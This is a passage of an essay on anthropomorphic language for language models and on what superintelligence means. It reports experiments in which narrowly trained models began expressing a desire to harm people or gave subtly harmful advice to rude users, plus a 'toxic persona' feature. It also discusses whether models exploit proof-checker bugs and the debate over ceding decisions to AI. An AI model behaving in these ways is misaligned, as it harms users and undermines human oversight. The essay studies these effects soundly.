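Dennett also had to explain why the intentional stance doesn't work trivially for everything. Saying that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there fits its behavior exactly but adds nothing, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. Saying that a chatbot "wants to please" is more useful, because it leads to predictions that the user could not have made before.

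Dennett goes further and holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behavior. He imagines Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street. They could predict the exact finger movements of a broker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but they might miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett considers this pattern as objective as anything the Martians can calculate. Flattery is a similar pattern, since an enormous number of token sequences would count as praise for the poem. One can accept this point about patterns without accepting Dennett's definition of a believer.

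### The case against human terms

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), written long before language models existed, the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized his field's habit of naming parts of programs after mental faculties. He writes, in a passage quoted in the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question". He says the researcher should instead call it "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands. The essay *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that stores the statement that happiness is a state of mind. If a programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program runs exactly as before, but it no longer seems to contain any knowledge about happiness.

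McDermott's test is still useful for labels. If companies called a model's "reasoning" text G0034, readers would want evidence that it explains the answer. But the names in the programs McDermott had in mind were only for human readers, whereas human vocabulary is also an input that shapes a language model's behavior. If a developer replaces "honest" with "G0034" in a model's system prompt, the model's answers may well change, though including "honest" doesn't guarantee that the model will be honest.

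The best-known recent warning about the word "believes" is Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). It advises people to keep reminding themselves how these systems work, because the better the systems imitate human language, the more human they seem. Some readers took him to mean that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor, a reading he rejects in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he asks how people use a word, and he looks for the situations where "belief" fits most naturally. In his example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks inside and reports back. People use the word for creatures whose behavior changes when they find something out.

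Shanahan then considers systems that come progressively closer to this. A bare language model only returns probabilities, so he finds talk of its beliefs misleading. A chatbot does behave in some way. Saying that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of" is natural and much shorter than describing its parameters, but the chatbot cannot go and look in the pot. Such language needs fewer and fewer qualifications when applied to systems that process images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot.

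By this standard, the word "believes" fits many systems of 2026 better than it fitted the chatbots of 2022. A coding agent that runs a test, gets an error and changes its approach does something close to looking in the pot. Saying that the agent stopped because it believed the tests had passed is a useful explanation that an engineer can check against the log. Dennett reached a similar conclusion about a thermostat. A simple thermostat could just as well control a water tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say its internal state is about heat. If engineers gave it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying fuel, it would suit fewer and fewer other settings, and saying that it had beliefs about this particular room would make more sense.

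Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng are more concerned with habits of thought than with single words. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, they first measure how common human-like descriptions are. Their method hides the name of the system in a sentence and has RoBERTa, an older language model, fill the gap. The score is

A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

For example, if "he" and "she" together get a probability of 3 percent and "it" gets 2 percent, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. A sentence that scores above zero counts as anthropomorphic, and so does an abstract with at least one such sentence. Among computer science papers that mention a system, network or model, the share with anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. For papers on language models, it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent.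 These levels are uncertain because the paper's chart of the same trends has an axis that stops at 30 percent, but the chart also shows an increase. In a separate collection of language research, papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates. The score identifies sentences that would suit a person, but it doesn't measure whether they misled anyone.

Ibrahim and Cheng then identify five assumptions that they think researchers take over from the human case, and collect alternatives to each:

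| Stage | Assumption | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best for models | Process raw bytes instead of pieces of words; reason in the network's internal numbers instead of in language |
| Alignment | Models must reason about human values to be safe and helpful | Write detailed specifications for each role, such as teacher or assistant; keep outputs within bounds, as control engineers do |
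| Evaluation | Tests should measure models as they measure people | Test for weaknesses that next-token training is likely to cause |
| Explaining behavior | Human-like behavior reflects human-like intentions | Treat it as role play or simulation, and study the training data |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Offer structured inputs and guided steps |

Ibrahim and Cheng's point about evaluation is the most convincing. They cite studies in which a model's accuracy depended on how common the task or answer was in ordinary text. An exam for students would not test for this, because nobody expects a student who can do a calculation to fail when the answer is an unusual number. The proposal to have models reason in internal numbers has a serious drawback, because people could no longer read the reasoning to check for problems.

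Ibrahim and Cheng warn that treating flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, as a character flaw encourages remedies designed for people, such as prompts about independence. An engineer who thought of it as output that follows the user's words too closely might look at the training data first, but would still need human judgment to decide how close is too close. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use both kinds of description, and they credit human terms with helping to inspire several successful methods.

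### The case for human terms

In his reply to Flake, Goedecke argues that human terms suit assistants because of how developers make them. A base model can continue text in any voice, and small changes to the prompt can produce very different answers. An assistant responds in much the same manner over hundreds of conversations because, Goedecke says, post-training restricts the model to the kind of text that a single human personality might produce. So when he calls OpenAI's 4o "more obsequious" than its o3, he is describing a real and stable difference in a few words. One could say instead that 4o more often produces sequences that a human would read as obsequious, but Goedecke compares this to insisting that a television character was only written to act in ways that viewers would find unpleasant.

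The longer version also still contains the word "obsequious". It moves the judgment from the model to the reader, but it keeps the human concept and predicts the same behavior. Goedecke's argument is therefore strong for words that describe a manner of behaving, such as "obsequious", "terse" or "cautious", but weaker for words that also imply a cause. Calling Kimi's reaction to an insult "vindictive" both describes and explains the behavior, and the explanation is probably wrong.

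Goedecke also makes a moral argument for erring on the side of empathy, since people have often underestimated the inner lives of others. Descartes, for example, thought that animals were automata without feelings. Goedecke adds that bullying something human-like may be bad for the bully even if it harms nobody else. These may be good reasons to treat a chatbot politely, but they do not make "obsequious" or any other description more accurate.

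Giancotti points out in *There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking and There Is Thinking* that biologists have had a similar argument for about 150 years. Darwin admitted that "natural selection" seems to imply a conscious choice but kept the term. The primatologist Frans de Waal defended describing animals in human terms, provided observers know the species well. For example, a rhesus monkey that seems to grin with delight is baring its teeth because it feels intimidated. De Waal also wanted such terms to lead to tests. If chimpanzees seem to deceive each other with false alarms, researchers can work out what evidence would demonstrate deception and then look for it.

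De Waal could appeal to common ancestry, since chimpanzee and human brains have much in common. Giancotti notes that people have no such kinship with a language model. If human concepts fit models at all, it must be for another reason.

### The network and the character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, begins with what a base model has to learn. In one example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue this story well, the network needs some representation of what Linda and David each know and want. By training on a great deal of such text, it learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional, which Marks and colleagues call personas. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. When users talk to Claude, they are mostly dealing with this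 character, roughly as readers of a novel deal with its hero rather than its author.

The word "Claude" can refer to either the network or the Assistant. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the network, but they think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as it is sensible to say that David wanted the job. They expect this to help developers predict how training will change the Assistant. For each training example, a developer should ask what sort of character would give that reply, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

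In the simplest version of the theory, training works like Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

new odds = old odds × P(reply | malicious) / P(reply | well-meaning)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network starts with a 2 percent probability that the Assistant is malicious. Malicious programmers put a security hole in half of their programs, and well-meaning ones do so in 1 percent. After one example with a security hole, the odds of malice go from 2 : 98 to (2 × 0.5) : (98 × 0.01), or 1 : 0.98, a probability of just over 50 percent. But if the user in the example had asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, both kinds of programmer would have supplied it, and the probability would have stayed near 2 percent. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong for the evidence.

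Experiments have nevertheless found both effects. Models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests later expressed a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This did not happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code. In another experiment, a model trained on archaic bird names said that the United States has 38 states, as it did for a time in the nineteenth century. The theory also fits Anthropic's experiment with ethical dilemmas, in which examples of good advice improved a model's own conduct.

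Researchers have also found evidence inside the networks. A feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o becomes more active when narrow training has made the model misbehave broadly. The same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The misbehavior increased when researchers strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it. They call it a "toxic persona" feature. It passes McDermott's test because it would have the same effects if it were named G0034. However, Marks and colleagues warn that features carried over from the base model may be easier to interpret than features that arise later. Researchers may therefore mostly find evidence that favors the theory.

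If post-training mainly selects among existing characters, base models should already be able to represent those characters. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers could detect the emotion in a text from a base model's internal state as accurately as from a finished assistant's. This supports the claim that post-training reuses existing representations, though representing the emotion in a text is different from acting on it.

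*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) reports a more surprising test. Amram told an assistant model that it loved either owls or trains and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists show no visible trace of either. Amram then placed the lists after a description of an assistant that loves owls, or of one that loves trains, and measured which description made the numbers more probable to the base model. Given one set of 30 lists from each source, this method would rank the two correctly about 96 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When Amram showed the assistant model that had written the lists both instructions and asked which one had produced them, it was right only 61 percent of the time. The network's probabilities contained information that the Assistant's answers did not, whereas a person who can tell two things apart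 can usually say so when asked. For lists by owl lovers and eagle lovers, however, asking worked nearly as well.

*Story Imprinting* complicates the theory. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on 8,000 short stories with only human characters. In half of the stories, a helpful character may start talking about bees when someone says not to do something; in the other half, a dismissive character talks about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the Assistant showed the helpful character's habit in about 50 percent of ordinary conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 percent. This suggests that the network represents the Assistant and helpful humans in similar ways, as Marks and colleagues would expect. But the stories contained no information about the Assistant, and no familiar type of person responds to "don't" with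 facts about bees, so asking what sort of character would say this gives the wrong prediction or none. The researchers suggest that the network matches patterns in its internal states, an explanation in less human terms.

Marks and colleagues do not know how much of an AI assistant's behavior the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, some people think the network has alien goals of its own and only wears the Assistant as a mask. They call the network a "shoggoth", after a fictional monster. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system, which runs the character but has no goals of its own. In between, the network might have learned a simple rule for choosing among characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or it could switch to a character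 whose knowledge ends in 2020, which would give the user a false impression without any character lying.

One of their experiments counts against the pure operating-system view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to choose between a probability puzzle and a request to help poison a city's water. When the model continued the message, the coin landed on the side for the puzzle 88 percent of the time and on the side for the poisoning request 1 percent of the time. The base model gave the two results roughly equal probability across many versions of the test. So the Assistant's preferences affected the text even when the model was writing as the user.

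Marks and colleagues explain strange errors less convincingly. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered "No", and then corrected itself. They suggest that the network was trying to play a consistent character and failed. That may be true, but if human-like behavior supports the theory and any other behavior counts as a failure to play the character, conversations alone can hardly refute it. The training experiments are better evidence because their results could have contradicted the theory. Friendly conversation is weak evidence in any case, because a simpler explanation is that developers train assistants to behave like people. Anthropic's summary, *The persona selection model*, grants "some truth" to that explanation.

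The theory may also become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning, which rewards results whether or not a human would have reached them that way. Chess programs have become superhuman through such training without any human characters to imitate. Marks and colleagues saw no decline in the theory's usefulness during 2025, when developers used much more of this training, but they consider a later decline plausible. The forum post *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true for now but argues that it will fail for superintelligent systems, because the training text contains no real superintelligence. A network would have to extrapolate what a superintelligent Claude would do, and the result might not share human values. A commenter replied that traits acquired earlier in training would probably persist.

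### Prediction, inner life and ability

Someone who says that a model "knows" or "wants" something may mean only that the word helps predict what the model does. But listeners may think the speaker also means that the model has an inner life, or that it is as capable as a person who knew or wanted the same thing. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

The claim about prediction has the most support, but it needs testing case by case. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helpful character gives subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. "Turns on people who insult it" summarizes this assistant well. But human experience would not have led anyone to expect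 this behavior, because novelists who write about treacherous advisers do not usually become treacherous themselves. A tester who relied on that intuition and was always polite would have missed the harmful advice.

A model's own statements are poor evidence that it has an inner life. A Claude model in charge of some vending machines once promised a buyer that it would deliver the order in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. A human employee who said this would have looked in a mirror or remembered getting dressed. Claude had no clothes, and Marks and colleagues think the network was drawing on human characters from its training text. A statement such as "I'm frustrated" could arise the same way.

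Words for emotions can still help predict a model's behavior. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. An observer could expect bad moves after signs of panic without deciding whether the model felt anything. None of this proves that models lack experiences. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible but highly uncertain that models have them, and Goedecke doubts it but isn't sure.

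The claim about ability fails most clearly. Models with advanced mathematical skills have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Nobody would expect this mistake from a person with the same skills, because people learn to compare decimals long before calculus. Marks and colleagues explain such errors by comparing the network to an author who thinks that water boils at 50°C. This author can invent a brilliant and truthful chemist, but the chemist will still get the boiling point wrong. Similarly, good evidence that an assistant is honest is a reason to expect that it won't deliberately mislead a user about a sum, but the user still has to check the sum.

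## What it means to call a model superintelligent

Language models have ranked 9.11 above 9.9, and in 2026 they solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Whether to call them superintelligent depends first on what the word means.

### Bostrom's definition

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance "greatly exceeds" that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". He says the program Deep Fritz doesn't qualify, because it excels at chess but does nothing else. When a system far exceeds people in only one field, he adds the field to the term, as in "engineering superintelligence".

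Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers only performance. It leaves open what the system consists of and whether it has experiences, so an algorithm could qualify. A chess engine is already a superhuman algorithm, though only at chess.

Chess ratings also give some idea of what "greatly" could mean. If two players have ratings A and B, the first player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

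where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Magnus Carlsen's record rating is 2882, and the best engines have ratings of around 3600. The two figures come from separate lists, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 718 points gives Carlsen an expected score of about 1.6 in 100 games. The engine gets this advantage from arithmetic that its programmers understand and could, with enough paper and centuries, carry out by hand.

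Bostrom needs the word "virtually" because humans can already perform perfectly in some domains. A child can learn to play perfect tic-tac-toe, for example, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child.

### What models have proved

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a conjecture about a kind of puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", and the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies all of them. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest puzzles. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on this assumption.

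On October 26, 2026, the company announced in OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its model had refuted the hypothesis. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the new algorithm's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving out a much smaller factor, it is

2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually drops below 2ᶜⁿ for every positive c. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is still 1 at 65,536 variables, where the algorithm is no faster than trying every choice, and it falls to one half only at 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) variables. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the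 algorithm will beat the methods programmers already use on such puzzles. A model can therefore far surpass people on a famous question without producing anything they can use.

Anthropic had found its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, generating 14 million tokens, roughly the length of a hundred novels.

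People had a larger part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for any x above 2,657 the estimate is wrong by less than

√x × ln x / 8π

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the standard estimate of that count is off by at most about 1.1 million. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis on November 20, 2026. By his account, summarized in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he first directed the search to an easier version of the problem, then to a setting that might let him combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

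In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns when two shapes count as the same. The conjecture was that there are no "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, meaning spheres that have continuous pairings with the ordinary one but none that is smooth in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference between continuous and smooth pairings with the function y = x³. It pairs every number with exactly one number, with no jumps in either direction. But it is smooth in only one direction, because the graph of the reverse function, the cube root, is vertical at zero. This hardly matters for a line, because another pairing, y = x, is smooth both ways. The model constructed spheres that have no such pairing with the ordinary sphere.

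OpenAI's papers give two proofs of this result. One uses mathematical objects called lasagna modules, which Kim Morrison defined with two colleagues some years ago. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) writes that this proof follows a program Morrison helped develop. So the model went further than any mathematician had, starting from tools that mathematicians had built.

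### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Readers don't have to trust a company's claims about these results, because each comes with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof has had every step checked down to the basic rules of logic, usually with software because there are so many. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) calls this kind of checking far more stringent than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing.

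The checking program can be much simpler than whatever found the proof. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines, which is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran nanoda, a checker written independently of Lean's own, and it accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

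People still have to read what the computer has proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is 3 or more. This version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the two lines as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any attempted proof. A statement that is accidentally too weak would be harder to notice, because it may be easy to prove. OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who checked only whether there was Lean code would have been misled.

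Mathematicians took these precautions with the Riemann hypothesis. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's main mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

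The proof checkers could have bugs too. During 2026, models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether a model would exploit one instead of writing a valid proof. Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen a model do this without being told to try. But he built a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. Con-leche was one of the programs that accepted the Riemann proof.

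The Lean proof for the exotic spheres uses a different method from the lasagna modules and covers a single example, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many exotic spheres exist, which the Lean proof does not cover.

A checker can confirm that a theorem is true without helping anyone see why. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". OpenAI describes its manuscripts as raw research data that specialists still have to turn into understanding. People can inspect any line of these proofs and still not grasp the whole, which is also true of the models that found them.

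### Jagged capability

Performance is uneven even within mathematics. In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems, but Fortnow points out in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given. OpenAI has also withdrawn three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, the kind of mistake students make in exams. None of the three had Lean code.

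Results can also depend on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Whether the model matches people on this test can therefore depend on which setup is used. The rapid improvement is also a reason not to assume that any particular weakness is permanent.

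*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) offers a more practical measure, the share of tasks from OpenAI's research staff that the company's agents complete without help. It estimates that for tasks of two to four hours, this share rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The October rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success at one did not affect success at the other, the agents would complete both in about 20 percent of cases (0.79 × 0.25). A system's weakest skill can therefore limit how much of a job it can do alone, however strong its other skills are.

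Some of the worst results are on questions that a county clerk could answer. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. NPR reported that 14 percent of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The error rate was one in ten for ChatGPT and one in three for Claude. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version.

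These questions are probably hard for models because the answers differ from place to place and change between elections. Training text will contain both old and current rules. Developers can reward a model automatically for a valid proof, but no existing program can check the location of every polling place. So a model's strengths depend on what developers can check and what information the model has, and these don't closely match what people find difficult.

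On this evidence, current models are far better than people at some mathematics, but they are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense. One could reasonably call the strongest of them superhuman at finding certain kinds of proof, in the way Bostrom speaks of an engineering superintelligence.

### Two mistaken inferences

Some people conclude that a model cannot surpass human beings because it is only an algorithm. The chess engine already refutes this. A more careful version of the argument is that a model trained to imitate people can be no better than the people it imitates, but even this is wrong when their mistakes differ. Suppose that chess players of a certain strength find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise choose equally among three worse ones. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2. Setting the sampling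 temperature to 0.25 raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales the results, so the best move now has a probability of

0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴ + 3 × 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.84

The model trained to imitate the players plays better than any of them. If the players had mostly made the same mistake, sampling at a lower temperature would have made the model repeat it more often. Training with rewards for correct results removes this dependence on what people do, because a proof checker accepts a valid proof whether or not any person would have written it.

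A better reason to expect limits is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not forecast elections much better than trained people, especially those who work in teams with simple software. They think good forecasters are already nearly as accurate as possible, because so much depends on chance. They may be wrong about elections, but this is the right kind of argument because it would apply equally to an algorithm, a brain or anything else.

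Other people draw the opposite conclusion, that because a model surpasses them in one field, they should defer to it in every field. Abilities do tend to improve together, so a model that is better at mathematics than its predecessor will usually be better at law and medicine too. But this only supports a comparison with the older model. A voter choosing between a chatbot and the local election office needs to know how accurate each is on voting rules, which can't be inferred from the chatbot's mathematical ability.

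The sign error shows that the inference is unsafe even in mathematics. Mathematicians had better reason than anyone to defer to Claude after the Riemann proof appeared, but they still spent the next day checking it. Deference makes most sense when a system has a measured record on similar questions, or when checking would be more trouble than the occasional mistake.

A model whose capabilities are too jagged to rely on can still be dangerous enough to require precautions. Suppose a model can break into one computer network in ten (an invented figure). It would be a poor adviser for a company testing its own network, because it would miss nine weaknesses out of ten. But a criminal who used it on 50 unrelated networks would have a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of breaking into at least one.

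Few people who fear superintelligence recommend obeying it, though they are often accused of being in awe of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, responded to the Riemann proof by comparing it to a private company's announcement that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 percent. In his comparison, nobody could make a bomb from the uranium yet, but the same process might soon produce something that could kill everyone.

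### Normal technology, cultural technology and superintelligence soon

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. Yudkowsky also argues that this proof is harder to dismiss than AI's earlier successes, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign, whereas the earlier problems could have been famous ones that happened to be easy for AI.

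How much AI research AI can take over depends heavily on how testable that research is. Some of it can be checked, as in mathematics, because a researcher can change a training method and measure whether the penalty falls. But large experiments are slow and expensive, and no checker can determine which question is worth a month of computing time. The rise from 23 to 46 percent in OpenAI's figures supports Yudkowsky's view that AI is getting better at this work. It is weaker evidence that AI will soon do all of it, because researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and a task of two to four hours is a small part of a research project.

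Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the speed of such progress determines how fast the world changes. They compare AI to electricity, which was invented long before it transformed factories, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. They call AI "normal" in their title, but they expect it to have large effects over decades, as people learn to use it and institutions adapt. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what people allow it to affect. They think audits, limits on access and other ordinary safeguards can keep people in control of very capable systems.

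The mathematical results of 2026 don't refute this view, because it is mainly about adoption. A proof that nobody can read and an algorithm that helps only with 10⁷⁷ variables illustrate how far an invention can be from practical use. The evidence on jobs is also mixed so far. The view is less convincing for systems that require little adaptation. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit from electric motors, but an AI agent can use the software an office already has, and a criminal can use a capable model without waiting for institutions to change.

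*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, a 2025 article in Science by Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, argues against seeing models as minds. It compares them to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and much of that knowledge is lost. On this view, someone who asks a model a question is consulting a condensed version of what many people have written, so asking whether the model is smarter than a person makes as little sense as asking that about a library.

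This view explains the voting results fairly well, since a summary of many documents is unreliable for one county's current rules. It also fits the exotic spheres result, in which the model combined and extended tools from several mathematicians. It fits the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis less well, because no library contained that algorithm and Claude found it without anyone's guidance. Farrell and colleagues could answer that markets also reveal things no trader knew. But the comparison to a library is strained if the model can prove new theorems overnight, and people would want to know what it might do next.

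Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes systems made of many smaller intellects working together, and he treats companies and scientific communities as weaker examples. A cultural technology, as Farrell's group uses the term, could therefore become superintelligent without being a single mind. Farrell's group and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether such a system would pursue goals of its own, and its ability to prove theorems does not settle that question.

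### Whether the bold claims were hype

Past forecasts are one way to test the common criticism that grand descriptions exaggerate what AI can do. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI predictions and found that nearly every group had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Company leaders, whom critics most often accuse of hype, were slightly too optimistic.

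Todd's own forecast was also too low, although he had been more bullish than most. He predicted that models would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue is evidence about adoption as well as ability, so this result counts more heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor's view than the mathematics result does.

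Fortnow's experience was similar. In a 2022 article, he described a dream in which AI would fill in the details of the proofs in his papers and verify them, which he thought was a long way off. He now writes that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself in less than five years. He has given up predicting what it will prove next, though he still believes P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field, needs techniques that AI will not come up with on its own.

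These results make it hard to argue that the bold forecasts of the past few years were mostly hype, but they don't vindicate every bold claim. Todd could score predictions about benchmarks and revenue because they were precisely defined and their dates had arrived, whereas "superintelligence by 2030" has no agreed test and its date is still to come. Past underestimates also don't guarantee future ones, since forecasters may now overcorrect. Still, the record is a reason not to dismiss a prediction about AI just because it sounds like something a company would say.

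### Who should decide

If AI systems eventually exceed people at nearly everything, people might conclude that the systems should make the important decisions. AI companies argued publicly about this in November 2026. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, both said people should stay in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

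Amodei's reply appeared in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he favors surrendering human free will, and he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All of these companies compete for customers and government goodwill, so their leaders' statements are poor evidence of what they would do with a superintelligent system.

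Amodei's distinction is sound but limited. A passenger who lets software drive has already chosen the destination, and regulators can compare the software's crash rate with that of human drivers. Governing, however, includes choosing the goals. Citizens disagree about how much to tax or which immigrants to admit, and no test can show which answer is correct, so it is unclear what it would mean for a system to "greatly exceed" them at making these choices. Even if a system were better at predicting the effects of each policy, that would not give it the right to choose. The political philosopher David Estlund calls the inference that whoever knows best should be in charge the expert/boss fallacy.

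The distinction is harder to apply to decisions that combine a task with a choice of values. A hospital might ask a model to rank patients for a scarce treatment. Predicting who will survive is a task, and doctors can measure how well the model does it. Deciding whether a young patient should go ahead of someone who has waited longer is a choice about fairness. The ranked list combines the two, so a hospital that accepted it because the predictions were good would also be accepting the model's choice about fairness, perhaps without noticing.

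## Magical thinking and cargo-cult prompting

Describing language models as magic could lead users to keep repeating phrases that once seemed to work, without testing them. This habit is usually called cargo-cult prompting, a name that goes back to a comparison the physicist Richard Feynman made in 1974.

### Feynman's runways

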